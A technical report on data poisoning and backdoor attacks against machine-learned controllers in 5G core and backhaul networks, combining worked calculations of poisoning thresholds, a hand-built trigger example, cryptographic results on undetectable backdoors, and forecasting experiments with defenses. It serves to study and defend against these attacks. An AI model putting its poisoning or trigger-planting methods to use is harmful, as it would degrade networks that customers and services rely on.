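# Data poisoning and backdoors in machine-learned controllers of mobile core and backhaul networks

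## Learned controllers in mobile core and backhaul networks, and how their training can be attacked

A mobile network has three main parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and their control software. The core network authenticates users, manages their sessions and forwards their traffic to the internet. The backhaul connects the two by fibre, microwave or satellite. Engineers have traditionally sized and controlled the core and backhaul with fixed rules and advance planning. Operators are now beginning to give some of this work to learned controllers, which are trained models whose output sets or directly informs an allocation of network resources.

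A model learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker who can change its training data can make it behave worse, or as the attacker wants. This is called data poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. When the model is a controller, these attacks can leave a link with too little capacity, keep an unused server running, or send a customer's traffic along the wrong path.

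### From the base station to the internet

When someone watches a video on a phone, the phone exchanges radio signals with a base station, and the backhaul carries the data between the base station and the core. Sande (2023), in *Resource Management and Backhaul Routing in Millimeter-Wave IAB Networks*, describes fibre as the future-proof choice for capacity and microwave as more common because it is easier to deploy. In the core, the data passes through a user plane function (UPF), a server that forwards user traffic to and from the internet.

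Other core functions manage the video's delivery without handling the video itself. *Towards Supporting Intelligence in 5G/6G Core Networks* (Chouman, Manias and Shami, 2022) describes their roles: one function handles the phone's registration and mobility, the session management function (SMF) sets up the session and selects the UPF, and a policy control function supplies the rules.

A person or a program has to decide how much capacity each network slice gets, where a slice is a share of the network reserved for one class of service or customer. They must also decide how many UPFs to run at a given hour, which path traffic takes where several backhaul routes lead to the core, and which UPF handles each new session. The choice of UPF also affects the backhaul. A UPF at the network's edge, near the user, can hand traffic to a local server, so less of it has to cross the backhaul to a central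 site.

### A forecast followed by a fixed rule

In one type of learned controller, a model forecasts the traffic that a slice or link will carry in the next few minutes, and a rule in ordinary software reserves that amount plus a margin. Only the forecast is learned, and an engineer can read the rule.

The forecaster is often a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network of fully connected layers that maps a list of numbers to one or more outputs, or it contains one. Here is a small one for a single backhaul link. Its input $x$ holds four numbers: the link's load in each of the last three five-minute intervals, and the hour of the day. Two hidden layers of eight units each transform the input, and an output layer turns the result into a capacity $c$:

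$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad c = w_3 \cdot h_2 + b_3$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $W_1, W_2, w_3$ and offsets $b_1, b_2, b_3$ total 121 adjustable numbers. Training starts from random values, compares each output with the load $d$ that the link carried in the next interval, measures the error with a loss function, and adjusts all 121 numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Every training sample affects these adjustments, so a false sample can distort the trained values.

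Bega, Gramaglia and colleagues (2019) built *DeepCog*, a full-sized neural network with convolutional layers followed by MLP layers. They trained it on two months of traffic that an operator recorded at its gateway in a metropolitan area with 470 4G base stations, and tested it on two further weeks. Every five minutes, the model takes the previous half hour of a slice's traffic at each base station and outputs the capacity that a datacentre should reserve for that slice. The tests covered datacentres in the core, at the network's edge and close to the radio equipment.

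Their loss function puts a price on each kind of error:

$$\ell(c, d) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } c < d \\ \gamma\,(c - d) & \text{if } c > d \end{cases}$$

A shortage of any size costs a fixed $\beta$, for instance the compensation owed to a customer, and each unit of unused capacity costs $\gamma$. During training, the fixed shortage cost is given a slight slope, because a flat loss gives no direction for adjusting the model's parameters. If $\beta = 2\gamma$ and demand is 6 units, reserving 7 costs $\gamma$ while reserving 5.9 costs $2\gamma$, so the model learns to err on the high side. Ordinary forecasts with a fixed margin of 5% of peak traffic added afterwards cost the operator roughly 140% to 400% more than this model's forecasts.

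The same formula also gives a loss of 2 when the controller reserves 3 for a demand of 6. An operator who checked for sabotage only by monitoring the controller's own loss would therefore see almost no difference between a link that is slightly short of capacity and one that has half of what it needs. The model also keeps its smallest margins in the core, because the combined traffic of hundreds of base stations is smoother and easier to predict, so there would be less spare capacity there to absorb a biased forecast.

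### A policy that outputs the action

The alternative design replaces the rule with a policy, a model that takes in the condition of the network and outputs the action itself, such as "send this session to server 7". Supervised learning can train a policy on recorded situations paired with the decisions that a planner or a slow optimisation program made in them. The policy learns to imitate those decisions, so anyone who alters the records of them can change what it learns to do.

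Reinforcement learning does not need recorded decisions. At each step, the model receives a state, which is a list of numbers describing the network at that moment, and chooses an action from those available to the controller. A score called the reward follows each action. During training, the model tries actions, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely.

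Soliman, Hussein and Lei (2026), in *LLM-based Multi-Criteria Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Efficient 5G UPF Selection*, built such a policy for placing sessions in the core. The state has 41 numbers: power use, traffic load and delay for each of 12 UPFs, two requirements of the session, and three weights for how much the operator currently cares about power, delay and traffic. The action is the choice of one UPF. The reward is −1 if that UPF lacks room or fails the session's requirements, and otherwise

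$$r = 1 - (w_p P + w_l L + w_t T)$$

where $P$, $L$ and $T$ are the chosen server's power, delay (latency) and traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. With roughly equal weights, a server at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 earns about 0.64. The policy is an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained for five million steps. In an emulated 5G core with 10 to 60 simulated phones, it earned a mean reward 16.89% higher than a version with fixed weights.

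Soliman and colleagues trained the policy on synthetic measurements, so false telemetry (the load, delay and loss figures that network equipment reports) would mislead the running policy but would not change what it has learned. To poison it, an attacker would have to tamper with the training simulator or the model file. A large language model translates operators' wishes and automated alerts into the three weights that set the controller's priorities. The software checks only that these weights are finite and non-negative, then scales them to sum to one. A false alert could therefore shift the priorities by producing weights that pass the check. The researchers list robustness to adversarial outputs of the language model as future work.

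Policies for choosing paths follow the same pattern. *Applications of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Communications and Networking* (2018), a survey, lists 5G controllers whose action is to split traffic over several paths. Their state is either the bandwidth requested between each pair of nodes or the delay and throughput. One controller's reward is based on mean delay, and another's on a fairness measure that gives less credit for extra capacity to those who already have plenty. Sande applied deep reinforcement learning to backhaul itself, in simulated networks where base stations relay one another's traffic by radio, and achieved an average of 0.2 Gbit/s more throughput than a simpler reinforcement learner.

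### Where the models live and how data reaches them

The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) is the standard place for such models in a 5G core. 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, defines it in TS 23.288, and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published an edition of that specification in 2024. The NWDAF gathers data, trains models and supplies statistics and predictions to other functions. It does not carry traffic, and the functions that receive its analytics decide how to use them. The harm a poisoned forecast can do therefore depends on whether an engineer reads it on a dashboard or an SMF acts on it within seconds.

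The NWDAF subscribes to reports from the SMF, the UPFs, other core functions and the operator's management system. According to ETSI's *TS 129 552 V19.7.0* (2026), which specifies the message flows, it can also collect performance measurements from the RAN and, through a gateway function, data from outside applications that the operator does not trust. A model in the core may thus depend on data that originates well beyond it. In Jeon and Pack's *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* (2023), for example, adding the phone's location and the state of the RAN to a throughput forecaster's inputs reduced its mean squared error from 0.29 to 0.14.

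A data repository in the core then stores the collected measurements. Under the 2024 specification, it checks whether a function requesting them is authorised, but this check cannot verify that a stored load figure is true.

A training function inside the NWDAF then fits a model to the stored data, and an inference function fetches the model and runs it. The two functions may run in different places, in which case the model is sent over the network. In the design that Jeon and Pack tested on open-source core software, one central NWDAF trains all the models and sends copies to small NWDAFs beside each core function. This makes responses faster, but if a central model were corrupted, its copies would be too.

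At the end of the path, a network function acts on the forecast or analysis. Jeon and Pack describe a policy function that raises a user's service level when throughput is forecast to fall, so that the UPF can reserve more resources for that user. In *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks*, Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a complete loop in open-source core software, in which the UPF reports traffic, the NWDAF stores and analyses it, and the SMF cuts off any device flagged as abnormal. Their loop is used for security and does not allocate capacity, but it shows that a core network can go from measurement to action without human involvement.

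The training cycle repeats because traffic patterns drift, and a model trained in spring becomes less accurate by autumn. 3GPP's *6.2A Procedure for ML Model Provisioning* allows the training function to determine that an existing model needs further training when it receives a request for a model. 3GPP's *TR 28.908 V18.1.0* (2024) lists retraining triggered by a threshold among its use cases.

The 2024 specification contains one safeguard against bad training data. The NWDAF may delete input from devices that behaved abnormally and build a new model without it. This safeguard covers only users' devices, so it does not apply to a UPF or backhaul router that reports false load. A user device's data also stays in the training set if its misbehavior is too slight for the abnormality analysis to detect.

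Training can also be spread over several sites. 3GPP's *TS 23.288 V19.1.0* (2024) describes federated learning in which a coordinating NWDAF sends a starting model to several others. Each trains the model on local data that it does not share, even with the coordinator, which merges the resulting updates. A variant includes outside applications as partners.

### Four attacks on one backhaul link

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker controls and when. The small forecaster from earlier can illustrate the differences. It monitors a microwave link whose traffic climbs steeply after six each evening, and a rule reserves capacity according to its forecast.

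In data poisoning, the attacker changes training samples. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker changes. An attacker with access to the data store might, for instance, lower the recorded load for the half hour after six, so that the evening rise appears to start late. A model trained on these records predicts no rise at six, even when its input readings are accurate. Each evening, the link has too little capacity until recent readings raise the forecast, and this continues after the attacker has left.

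The NIST taxonomy distinguishes attackers who control the labels of training samples, meaning the right answers, from those who do not. This distinction nearly disappears for a forecasting model, because the label for each sample is the next measurement. One false measurement therefore corrupts the label of one sample and the inputs of the samples that follow.

In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model directly instead of with its training data. If several regional sites train the forecaster jointly, a compromised site can send the coordinator corrupted updates that push the merged model towards low evening forecasts. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for cases where a supplier tampers with a model before delivering it.

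A backdoored forecaster predicts the evening climb in traffic correctly and passes its tests, but it forecasts almost no traffic when the readings contain the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at run time, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one. To control the inputs for a backhaul link, the attacker must shape the traffic or the reports about it at a chosen moment, which is hard for an outsider but easy for someone already inside the management network.

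In an evasion attack, the attacker gives the model false readings while it runs, such as a low load at six o'clock, and these cause a bad forecast. The attack doesn't change the model itself, so the errors stop when the false readings stop.

An evasion attack can turn into data poisoning if the operator stores the false inputs and retrains on them. For example, a false load figure that misleads a forecaster also goes into the data store and becomes a training sample at the next retraining, so the attacker doesn't need access to the store. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) describes this route for traffic steering in the RAN. Compromised phones send manipulated signals, the system stores the signals with its own wrong classifications, and later models train on both. Vassilev and colleagues report the same vulnerability in industrial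 control systems, whose attack detectors often retrain on operating data to keep up with drift.

Such contamination can look small. Suppose the forecaster retrains on a rolling two-month window of five-minute readings, about 17,280 samples, and the attacker falsifies the same half hour every evening for a week. The 42 false samples give a poisoning rate of 0.24%, but they make up about 12% of the samples for that half hour. The rolling window also helps the defender, because the false samples drop out after two months unless the attacker adds more.

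The network itself may reinforce a forecast that is too low. If the controller reserves too little capacity, traffic counters record only what the link carried, which is less than users wanted to send. The capped traffic is stored as a genuine measurement, and the next model is trained on data that seem to confirm the low forecast. The 2024 specification partly addresses this problem with a message that lets a function tell the NWDAF that it acted on earlier analytics in a way that may have affected the measured truth. Deciding what the training function should do with that warning is harder.

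### Six ways for a controller to fail

The attacks differ in method, but what an operator sees is a bad allocation. Six failure modes cover the cases that matter here.

| Failure mode | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-provisioning | The controller allocates less capacity than demand needs | The microwave link delays and drops packets after six |
| Over-provisioning | The controller allocates more capacity than demand needs, beyond the intended margin | UPFs run all night without sessions |
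| Unfair allocation between customers | One customer's slice goes short while another's holds capacity it does not need | A hospital's slice shrinks and a video service's grows |
| Oscillation | Allocations swing back and forth while demand stays steady | Traffic jumps between two backhaul paths every five minutes |
| Misrouting | Traffic goes to a path or UPF that serves it worse than another available one | A delay-sensitive session lands on a distant server |
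| Dormant fault | Allocations stay normal until a trigger appears in the input | The forecast collapses only when the readings show the chosen pattern |

A controller that applies a fixed rule to a forecast fails most directly by under- or over-provisioning, since the forecast is a single number. Under-provisioning is easier to notice because customers complain about shortages, whereas over-provisioning raises the power bill somewhat and looks much like caution. Unfair allocation can occur even when the total looks healthy, so it shows up only in figures for each slice. A policy that picks paths or servers naturally fails by misrouting traffic.

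Traffic can oscillate between links even without a bad forecast in the usual sense. If a controller moves all traffic to the emptier of two links, that link fills and the other empties, so the controller's next decision moves the traffic back. Good designs damp this oscillation, but poisoned data could teach a model to overreact again.

Unlike the others, the dormant fault is defined by when it occurs, and once triggered it can take any of their forms. It can also go undetected in the most obvious acceptance test, which is to run a new model on last month's traffic and compare its allocations with what the network needed. If that traffic never contained the trigger, a backdoored controller can score the same as a clean one.

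## What theory says about poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Theory addresses how much false data an attacker needs to push a controller into a particular failure, and whether an operator who examines a finished model can be sure of finding a backdoor. Most of the results below are proofs or calculations, and the experiments behind them used emails and images. None of this work involved an attack on a core network, a backhaul or a RAN, so it shows what is possible and under what conditions, but not how often attacks would work on real equipment.

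### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A poisoning attacker chooses only the data, and the operator's training then produces the model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write this as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup P_\delta,\, \theta)$$

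The constraint after "subject to" describes the operator's training. $D$ is the set of clean samples, and $P_\delta$ is the set of samples the attacker controls, after the changes $\delta$. The model's parameters are $\theta$, the training loss is $\mathcal{L}$, and $\theta^\star$ denotes the parameters that minimize this loss.

The part before it is the attacker's problem. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as lowering load readings without going below zero. $V$ is a set of clean samples, and $L$ is the trained model's error on them, which the attacker wants to maximize. An attacker who wants one specific failure, such as a shortage after six in the evening, can replace $L$ with a measure of that failure.

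### Which failure comes cheaply depends on the loss function

The problem has an exact solution when the model is a single number. Suppose a backhaul link carries 6 Gbit/s every evening, a controller learns one forecast $f$ of that load, and the operator reserves $f$ plus 10% headroom. An attacker changes a share $p$ (the poisoning rate) of the training records to 2 Gbit/s.

Under squared loss, training minimises the average squared gap between the forecast and the records:

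$$(1-p)(f-6)^2 + p\,(f-2)^2, \quad \text{which is smallest at} \quad f = 6 - 4p$$

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the forecast is 5.2 and the reserved capacity is 5.72 Gbit/s, which is too little. The break point is a rate of about 13.6%, where $1.1 \times (6 - 4p)$ falls to 6. Because the forecast is an average, more extreme readings do more damage. If the false records show zero traffic, the break point drops to 9.1%. A check that rejects implausible readings therefore forces the attacker to change more samples.

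Absolute loss counts the size of each gap without squaring it. Lowering $f$ slightly from 6 widens the gap to each genuine record and narrows the gap to each false one by the same amount, so the forecast stays at exactly 6 until half of the records are false, however low the false readings are. Real demand varies from evening to evening, which weakens this protection somewhat. With 20% of records falsely low, the forecast becomes the 37.5th percentile of genuine demand instead of the median.

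An operator who worries about shortages may prefer a controller that learns the 95th percentile of demand, so that the link runs short in only 5% of intervals. Its loss function weights each Gbit/s of shortage by 0.95 and each Gbit/s of surplus by 0.05. Suppose the attacker's false records, a fraction $p$ of the total, now show 10 Gbit/s instead of 2. Raising the forecast by 1 Gbit/s adds $0.05(1-p)$ to the average loss through the genuine records and removes $0.95p$ through the false ones. Once $p$ exceeds 5%, the average loss falls as the forecast rises, and the forecast jumps from 6 to 10. The attacker would have to falsify more than 95% of the records to lower the same controller's forecast to 2.

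The loss function of Bega and colleagues behaves differently again, because it assigns a fixed cost $\beta$ to any shortage and a cost $\gamma$ to each unit of surplus. Suppose that $\beta = 2\gamma$, true demand is 6 Gbit/s, and a share $p$ of the records falsely show 2 Gbit/s. A forecast of 6 has an expected cost of $4\gamma p$ from apparent surplus, while a forecast of 2 has an expected cost of $2\gamma(1-p)$ from shortages, so the forecast drops to 2 once $p$ exceeds one third. If an operator worried about shortages quadruples $\beta$, this threshold rises to two thirds. However, if the false records show 10 Gbit/s instead, the same change lowers the share needed to raise the forecast to 10 from two thirds to one third.

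| Loss function | Poisoning rate above which false readings of 2 cause under-provisioning | Poisoning rate above which false readings of 10 cause over-provisioning |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, plus 10% headroom | 13.6% | Any rate, in proportion |
| Absolute, plus 10% headroom | 50% | 50% |
| 95th percentile | 95% | 5% |
| Fixed shortage cost, $\beta = 2\gamma$ | 33% | 67% |
| Fixed shortage cost, $\beta = 8\gamma$ | 67% | 33% |

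The loss function therefore determines which failure is easier to cause. A percentile loss makes it almost impossible to cause shortages with false low readings, but very easy to cause over-provisioning. Over-provisioning can also do harm, because reserving 4 Gbit/s that one slice doesn't need on a shared link leaves 4 Gbit/s less for the others.

These rates are shares of the samples for one situation, not of the whole training set. In the earlier example of a half hour falsified every evening for a week, the rate for that half hour was about 12%. If the model learns that half hour separately, squared loss would leave the link with about 6.09 Gbit/s, which is still barely enough, and the shortage would begin with the ninth falsified evening. Under the 95th-percentile loss, four evenings of falsely high readings would cause the jump. A real neural network blends neighbouring times of day,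 so these counts are only a guide.

### Why exact solutions are impractical for neural networks

With a neural network, no simple formula gives $\theta^\star$. To improve a poisoned sample, the attacker needs to know how the trained parameters would shift if that sample changed a little. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), the standard calculation for a model with $k$ parameters inverts a $k \times k$ matrix of second derivatives, which takes time proportional to $k^3$ and memory proportional to $k^2$. For a forecaster with 121 parameters, the matrix has 14,641 entries and the calculation takes roughly 1.8 million steps, which is trivial. For a model with a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries and the calculation takes about $10^{18}$ steps, which the attacker must repeat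 each time the poisoned sample changes.

The calculation also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the loss. Neural networks have many minima, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches one. According to Cinà and colleagues, even the seemingly simpler task of choosing the best labels to flip, without changing the inputs, is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the best choice.

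A poisoning attack can do damage without being optimal. Muñoz-González and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of steps and worked backwards through those steps to estimate how each poisoned sample had affected the result. On a spam filter trained with 100 emails, their attack raised the error of an MLP with ten hidden units to as much as 25% when they controlled 15% of the data. The error of simpler linear models reached 30%. Poisoned emails computed for a linear model did less damage to the MLP, but the effect was still noticeable, so an attacker can do some damage without knowing the operator's exact model.

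These models and datasets were tiny. The survey by Cinà and colleagues found that attacks that degrade large networks generally assume the attacker controls a high fraction of the training samples, and it left open whether such attacks can seriously harm deep networks in practical settings. I would not take comfort from that uncertainty for learned controllers, because many of them are small and the attacker in the 6 Gbit/s example needed no optimisation.

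### How a small network can hold a backdoor

For a backdoor, the attacker's half of the two-level problem is to minimise the sum of two errors rather than to maximise error. The first is the model's ordinary error on clean samples, and the second is its error on triggered samples, measured against the output the attacker wants.

A network needs very little room for this. Take a controller that reserves a share of a link for one slice. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are the delays on two backhaul paths, scaled so that 1 is the highest value that the equipment reports. One hidden unit and one output are enough:

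$$h = \max(0,\; a + b - 1.9), \qquad c = 0.6 - 5h$$

When $a + b$ is at most 1.9, the unit $h$ is zero and the slice gets 0.6 of the link. If both inputs are 1, $h$ is 0.1 and the allocation falls to 0.1. If the inputs are close to that point, the allocation falls only partway. For example, inputs of 1 and 0.95 give an allocation of 0.35. A supplier could write these few weights into the model by hand. An attacker with access only to the data would add samples in which both delays are at their maximum and the recorded allocation is 0.1, and rely on training to produce something similar.

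Suppose the operator runs the controller on 10,000 recorded samples and the unit never activates. If the unit naturally activates with frequency $q$, the chance of seeing no activation is $(1-q)^{10{,}000}$. This falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 0.03%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that $q is no higher than that. With five-minute readings, a frequency of 0.03% still means about one activation every twelve days. The true assurance is weaker, because the calculation treats samples as independent and delay readings taken five minutes apart resemble each other.

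More importantly, the bound does not cover deliberate triggers. Someone who can set both delay readings can activate the unit at any time, however rare the combination is in ordinary traffic. Tests chosen to cover the input range work better here than recorded ones. Trying every combination of $a$ and $b$ in steps of 0.01 takes 10,201 tests, hardly more than before, and 55 of them activate the unit.

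### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Anyone who reads the weights of that two-input network can spot the odd unit, since it stays at zero on all normal data and has a large effect on the output. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, some models can contain backdoors that even careful inspection won't find.

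In this setting, a client pays an outside company to train a classifier that answers yes or no. The company returns the classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it flip the answer for any input by altering the input slightly. "Undetectable" means that no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. A difference may still exist, and a test with unlimited computing power could find it.

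The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model treats one part of its input as a message and another as the signature, and a valid pair switches on the hidden behaviour. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. But someone who reads the model's code might well notice the signature check.

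In the white-box version, the tester receives all the weights and the training data. The proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer. For networks with cosine units, finding the backdoor would be as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, which are also the basis for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For networks with ReLU units, it would be as hard as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which means detecting a faint pattern in only a few of the many dimensions of random data. Cryptographers and statisticians believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

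Further training may not help either. The same researchers showed how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical outputs and that gradient descent never changes. An operator who updated such a controller for new traffic would notice, because the model would have learned nothing. Training a model from scratch with trusted data, software and random numbers avoids the problem.

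The theorem applies much more to the risk from suppliers than to the risk from false telemetry, because an attacker who can only falsify load readings does not control the random numbers or the model's code. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, since existing statistical methods can pick up the traces that poisoned samples leave in a model. The title of a later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), states this distinction.

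In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended provable white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, to bring the result closer to networks that people use. They again assumed that sparse PCA is hard.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 work did not address whether the secret key gives its holder any real advantage. They report that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. Their own backdoor gives the trainer a provable advantage. It is also undetectable in a stricter sense, because the backdoored and honest models come from almost the same probability distribution, and even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

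The harm also differs in kind, because the key holder can make a large change to the input that hardly moves the output, rather than a small change that flips the answer. A controller might then give a congested network and a quiet one nearly the same allocation. But the proof requires whole-number inputs, a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The small forecaster described earlier expands four inputs into eight units, and the UPF-selection policy of Soliman and colleagues expands 41 into 256. Both also train their first layer, so the theorem covers neither.

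### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can find, much as washing hands removes germs that nobody can see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and prove that such removal works under certain conditions. Their method never runs the suspect model directly on the input of interest. It runs the model on random inputs, where a backdoor is unlikely to be active, and calculates the answer from those results.

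Suppose the operator of the two-input controller wants the right allocation when both delays are 1, which happens to be the trigger. The method draws two random points that lie on a straight line with that input, reads the model's output at each, and extends the line through the two outputs to the input of interest. The trigger region covers only 0.5% of the possible inputs, so in at least 99% of draws both points fall outside it. Both outputs are then 0.6, and so is the extrapolated answer. Repeating this several times and taking the median removes the rare bad draw. The operator gets 0.6 instead of the 0.1 that the model alone would have returned, without learning that there was a trigger.

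The 2022 paper also analysed an older defence, which averages the model's outputs over small random changes to the input. This fails if the attacker has corrupted the outputs for all nearby inputs. In the example, an input at the trigger stays inside the trigger region when each delay changes by up to 0.03.

For outputs that are quantities, such as capacities, the guarantee requires the correct answers to lie close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. A further result covers some functions of yes/no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The suspect model must also be accurate on most inputs drawn at random from the whole range. Evening traffic that climbs steeply after six is not close to linear, and there is no reason to expect a forecaster trained only on real traffic to be accurate on random combinations of readings that never occur. Small errors also grow, in proportion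 to the number of inputs in the basic linear method. For a quadratic function of 41 inputs, the general bound allows errors to grow by a factor of the order of 27,000, which would make a capacity figure useless.

Any such defence has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending is exactly as hard as learning the correct function. With limited computing power, defending is easier than learning, but impossible for models rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, meaning programs whose workings no efficient algorithm can work out. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the strong form of obfuscation that cryptographers use to plant such backdoors is still far from practical. A small MLP is unlikely to contain one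 of these backdoors.

### What the theorems leave out about real controllers

Cryptographic proofs describe what happens as the number of inputs and parameters grows, so they may not apply to the many controllers that are small. An operator could test the four-input forecaster on every combination of 100 values per input. This would take 100 million forecasts and about ten billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The search might miss a trigger that depended on exact digits, but measurement noise would make such a trigger hard to set off. With 41 inputs, the same search would need $10^{82}$ tests, so it quickly becomes impractical as controllers take in more telemetry.

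The theorems also assume that the attacker can change the input freely. In the 2022 constructions, the key holder adjusts chosen features of an input by small, exact amounts. A core or backhaul controller reads averages over many users, and these averages pass through counters, rounding and storage before they reach the model. The assumption is therefore realistic mainly for an attacker inside the management network.

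Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues wrote their definitions for yes/no answers, where an attack succeeds only if it flips the answer. A small change in how much capacity a controller reserves can also cause harm. If an attack makes the controller reserve 5.7 Gbit/s instead of 6.6, the link runs short when demand is 6. A proof about flipped answers does not measure this kind of harm.

These theorems also concern a single finished model and, mostly, a single input, but a controller's allocations change the traffic that it measures next and may train on later. Some guarantees do cover sequences of decisions, including those for SleeperNets, a backdoor attack on reinforcement learning, and for a defence that projects a policy's inputs onto the subspace that clean inputs occupy.

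Finally, an operator can limit a backdoor's effect without knowing whether one exists. If ordinary software guaranteed the slice in the two-input example at least 0.5 of the link, the slice would lose only 0.1 of the link when the trigger appeared, instead of 0.5. No theorem about undetectability rules this out, because the limit is outside the model.

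## Experiments with poisoned traffic forecasts on recorded network data

Poisoning is easy to test on recorded traffic. A researcher can falsify part of an operator's traffic history, train a forecaster on the altered data, and compare its forecasts with the traffic the network carried the following week. Most of the experiments below used records from RAN base stations. The experiments show how far false records can push a neural network's forecasts, but none used the forecasts to allocate capacity.

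### Twenty malicious cells in a hundred

In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li (2022) ran what they describe as the first systematic study of these attacks. They used records of text messages, calls and internet traffic that Telecom Italia released for Milan and the province of Trentino, each divided into a grid of cells. They treated each cell as one base station, picked 100 at random in each area, and kept the last seven days of data for testing.

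The main forecaster was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. It predicted a cell's next reading from that cell's most recent readings and those at the same point in earlier cycles. A central server trained one LSTM on data from all 100 cells.

In the attack, 20 of the cells are malicious. Each can change all of its own training records, by up to 20% of the gap between its lowest and highest traffic. A cell whose traffic ranges from 1 to 6 Gbit/s could therefore shift any reading by up to 1 Gbit/s. Malicious cells have no access to other cells' data and cannot coordinate with each other. Each one trains stand-in models on its own records and searches for the changes that most increase those models' error. This approximately solves the two-level problem described earlier. At every step,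 the search leaves out a random 80% of the changes, so that the stand-ins train on a mixture of clean and false data like the server's.

For Milan internet traffic, the LSTM's mean squared error rose by a factor of 3.4, from 0.108 to 0.368. The units are arbitrary, so the ratio matters more than the values. The average size of an error only doubled, because squaring magnifies large errors. Across the three kinds of traffic in the two areas, the LSTM's mean squared error rose by between 66% and 240%. A second model, with a convolutional layer in front of the LSTM, did somewhat better on two of the Trentino datasets, where its error rose by 28% and 44%.

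The attackers did not need to know which type of forecasting model the server used. False data designed against a different type still raised the error on Milan internet traffic to more than 2.5 times its level without poisoning. Random changes within the same limits did less damage, so searching for harmful changes made the attack more effective.

Telecom Italia's records appeared in 2015, before 5G and network slicing, and two of their three kinds of traffic are texts and calls. The age of the data probably matters less than the share of malicious cells. An attacker who had to break into base stations one at a time would struggle to reach 20% of them. But if one program collects the readings for a whole region, an attacker who compromised it could alter far more.

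### Filters that remove suspicious samples

Zheng and Li also tested ways to clean the training data. One existing filter removes the samples that lie farthest from the average sample. It lowered the error on Milan internet traffic to 0.239, but did worse than no defence on the other five datasets. For Trentino texts, it raised the error from 3.60 to 6.19, compared with 2.01 for a model trained on clean data. Honest and false samples lay at similar distances from the average, so the filter removed many honest samples.

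Traffic rarely changes much from one reading to the next, so their own filter adds up the jumps between neighbouring readings in each sample and deletes the 20% of samples with the largest totals. This lowered the error on Milan internet traffic to 0.137, which undid almost nine tenths of the damage. For Trentino internet traffic, the model trained on filtered data had a lower error than the one trained on the original records, probably because those records already contained outliers.

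For Trentino calls, however, the same filter raised the error from 1.14 to 1.54. Zheng and Li do not explain why. The most uneven fifth of the samples may include genuine surges, such as a crowd leaving a stadium. A forecaster used to set capacity must be trained on those surges, so an operator should check what such a filter deletes before trusting a lower average error.

The test also favoured the filter in two ways. The filter deleted 20% of the samples because 20% of the cells were malicious, but a real operator would not know that share. The attackers also did not account for the filter. Their search for the most harmful changes produced uneven data, while a gradual change would create few jumps for the filter to find.

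### Slow poisoning of a backbone monitor

Long before 5G, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied gradual poisoning of network data in a traffic monitor for Abilene, a backbone network in the United States. Abilene's long-distance links resemble those of a core network more than those of a RAN, although Abilene was not a mobile network.

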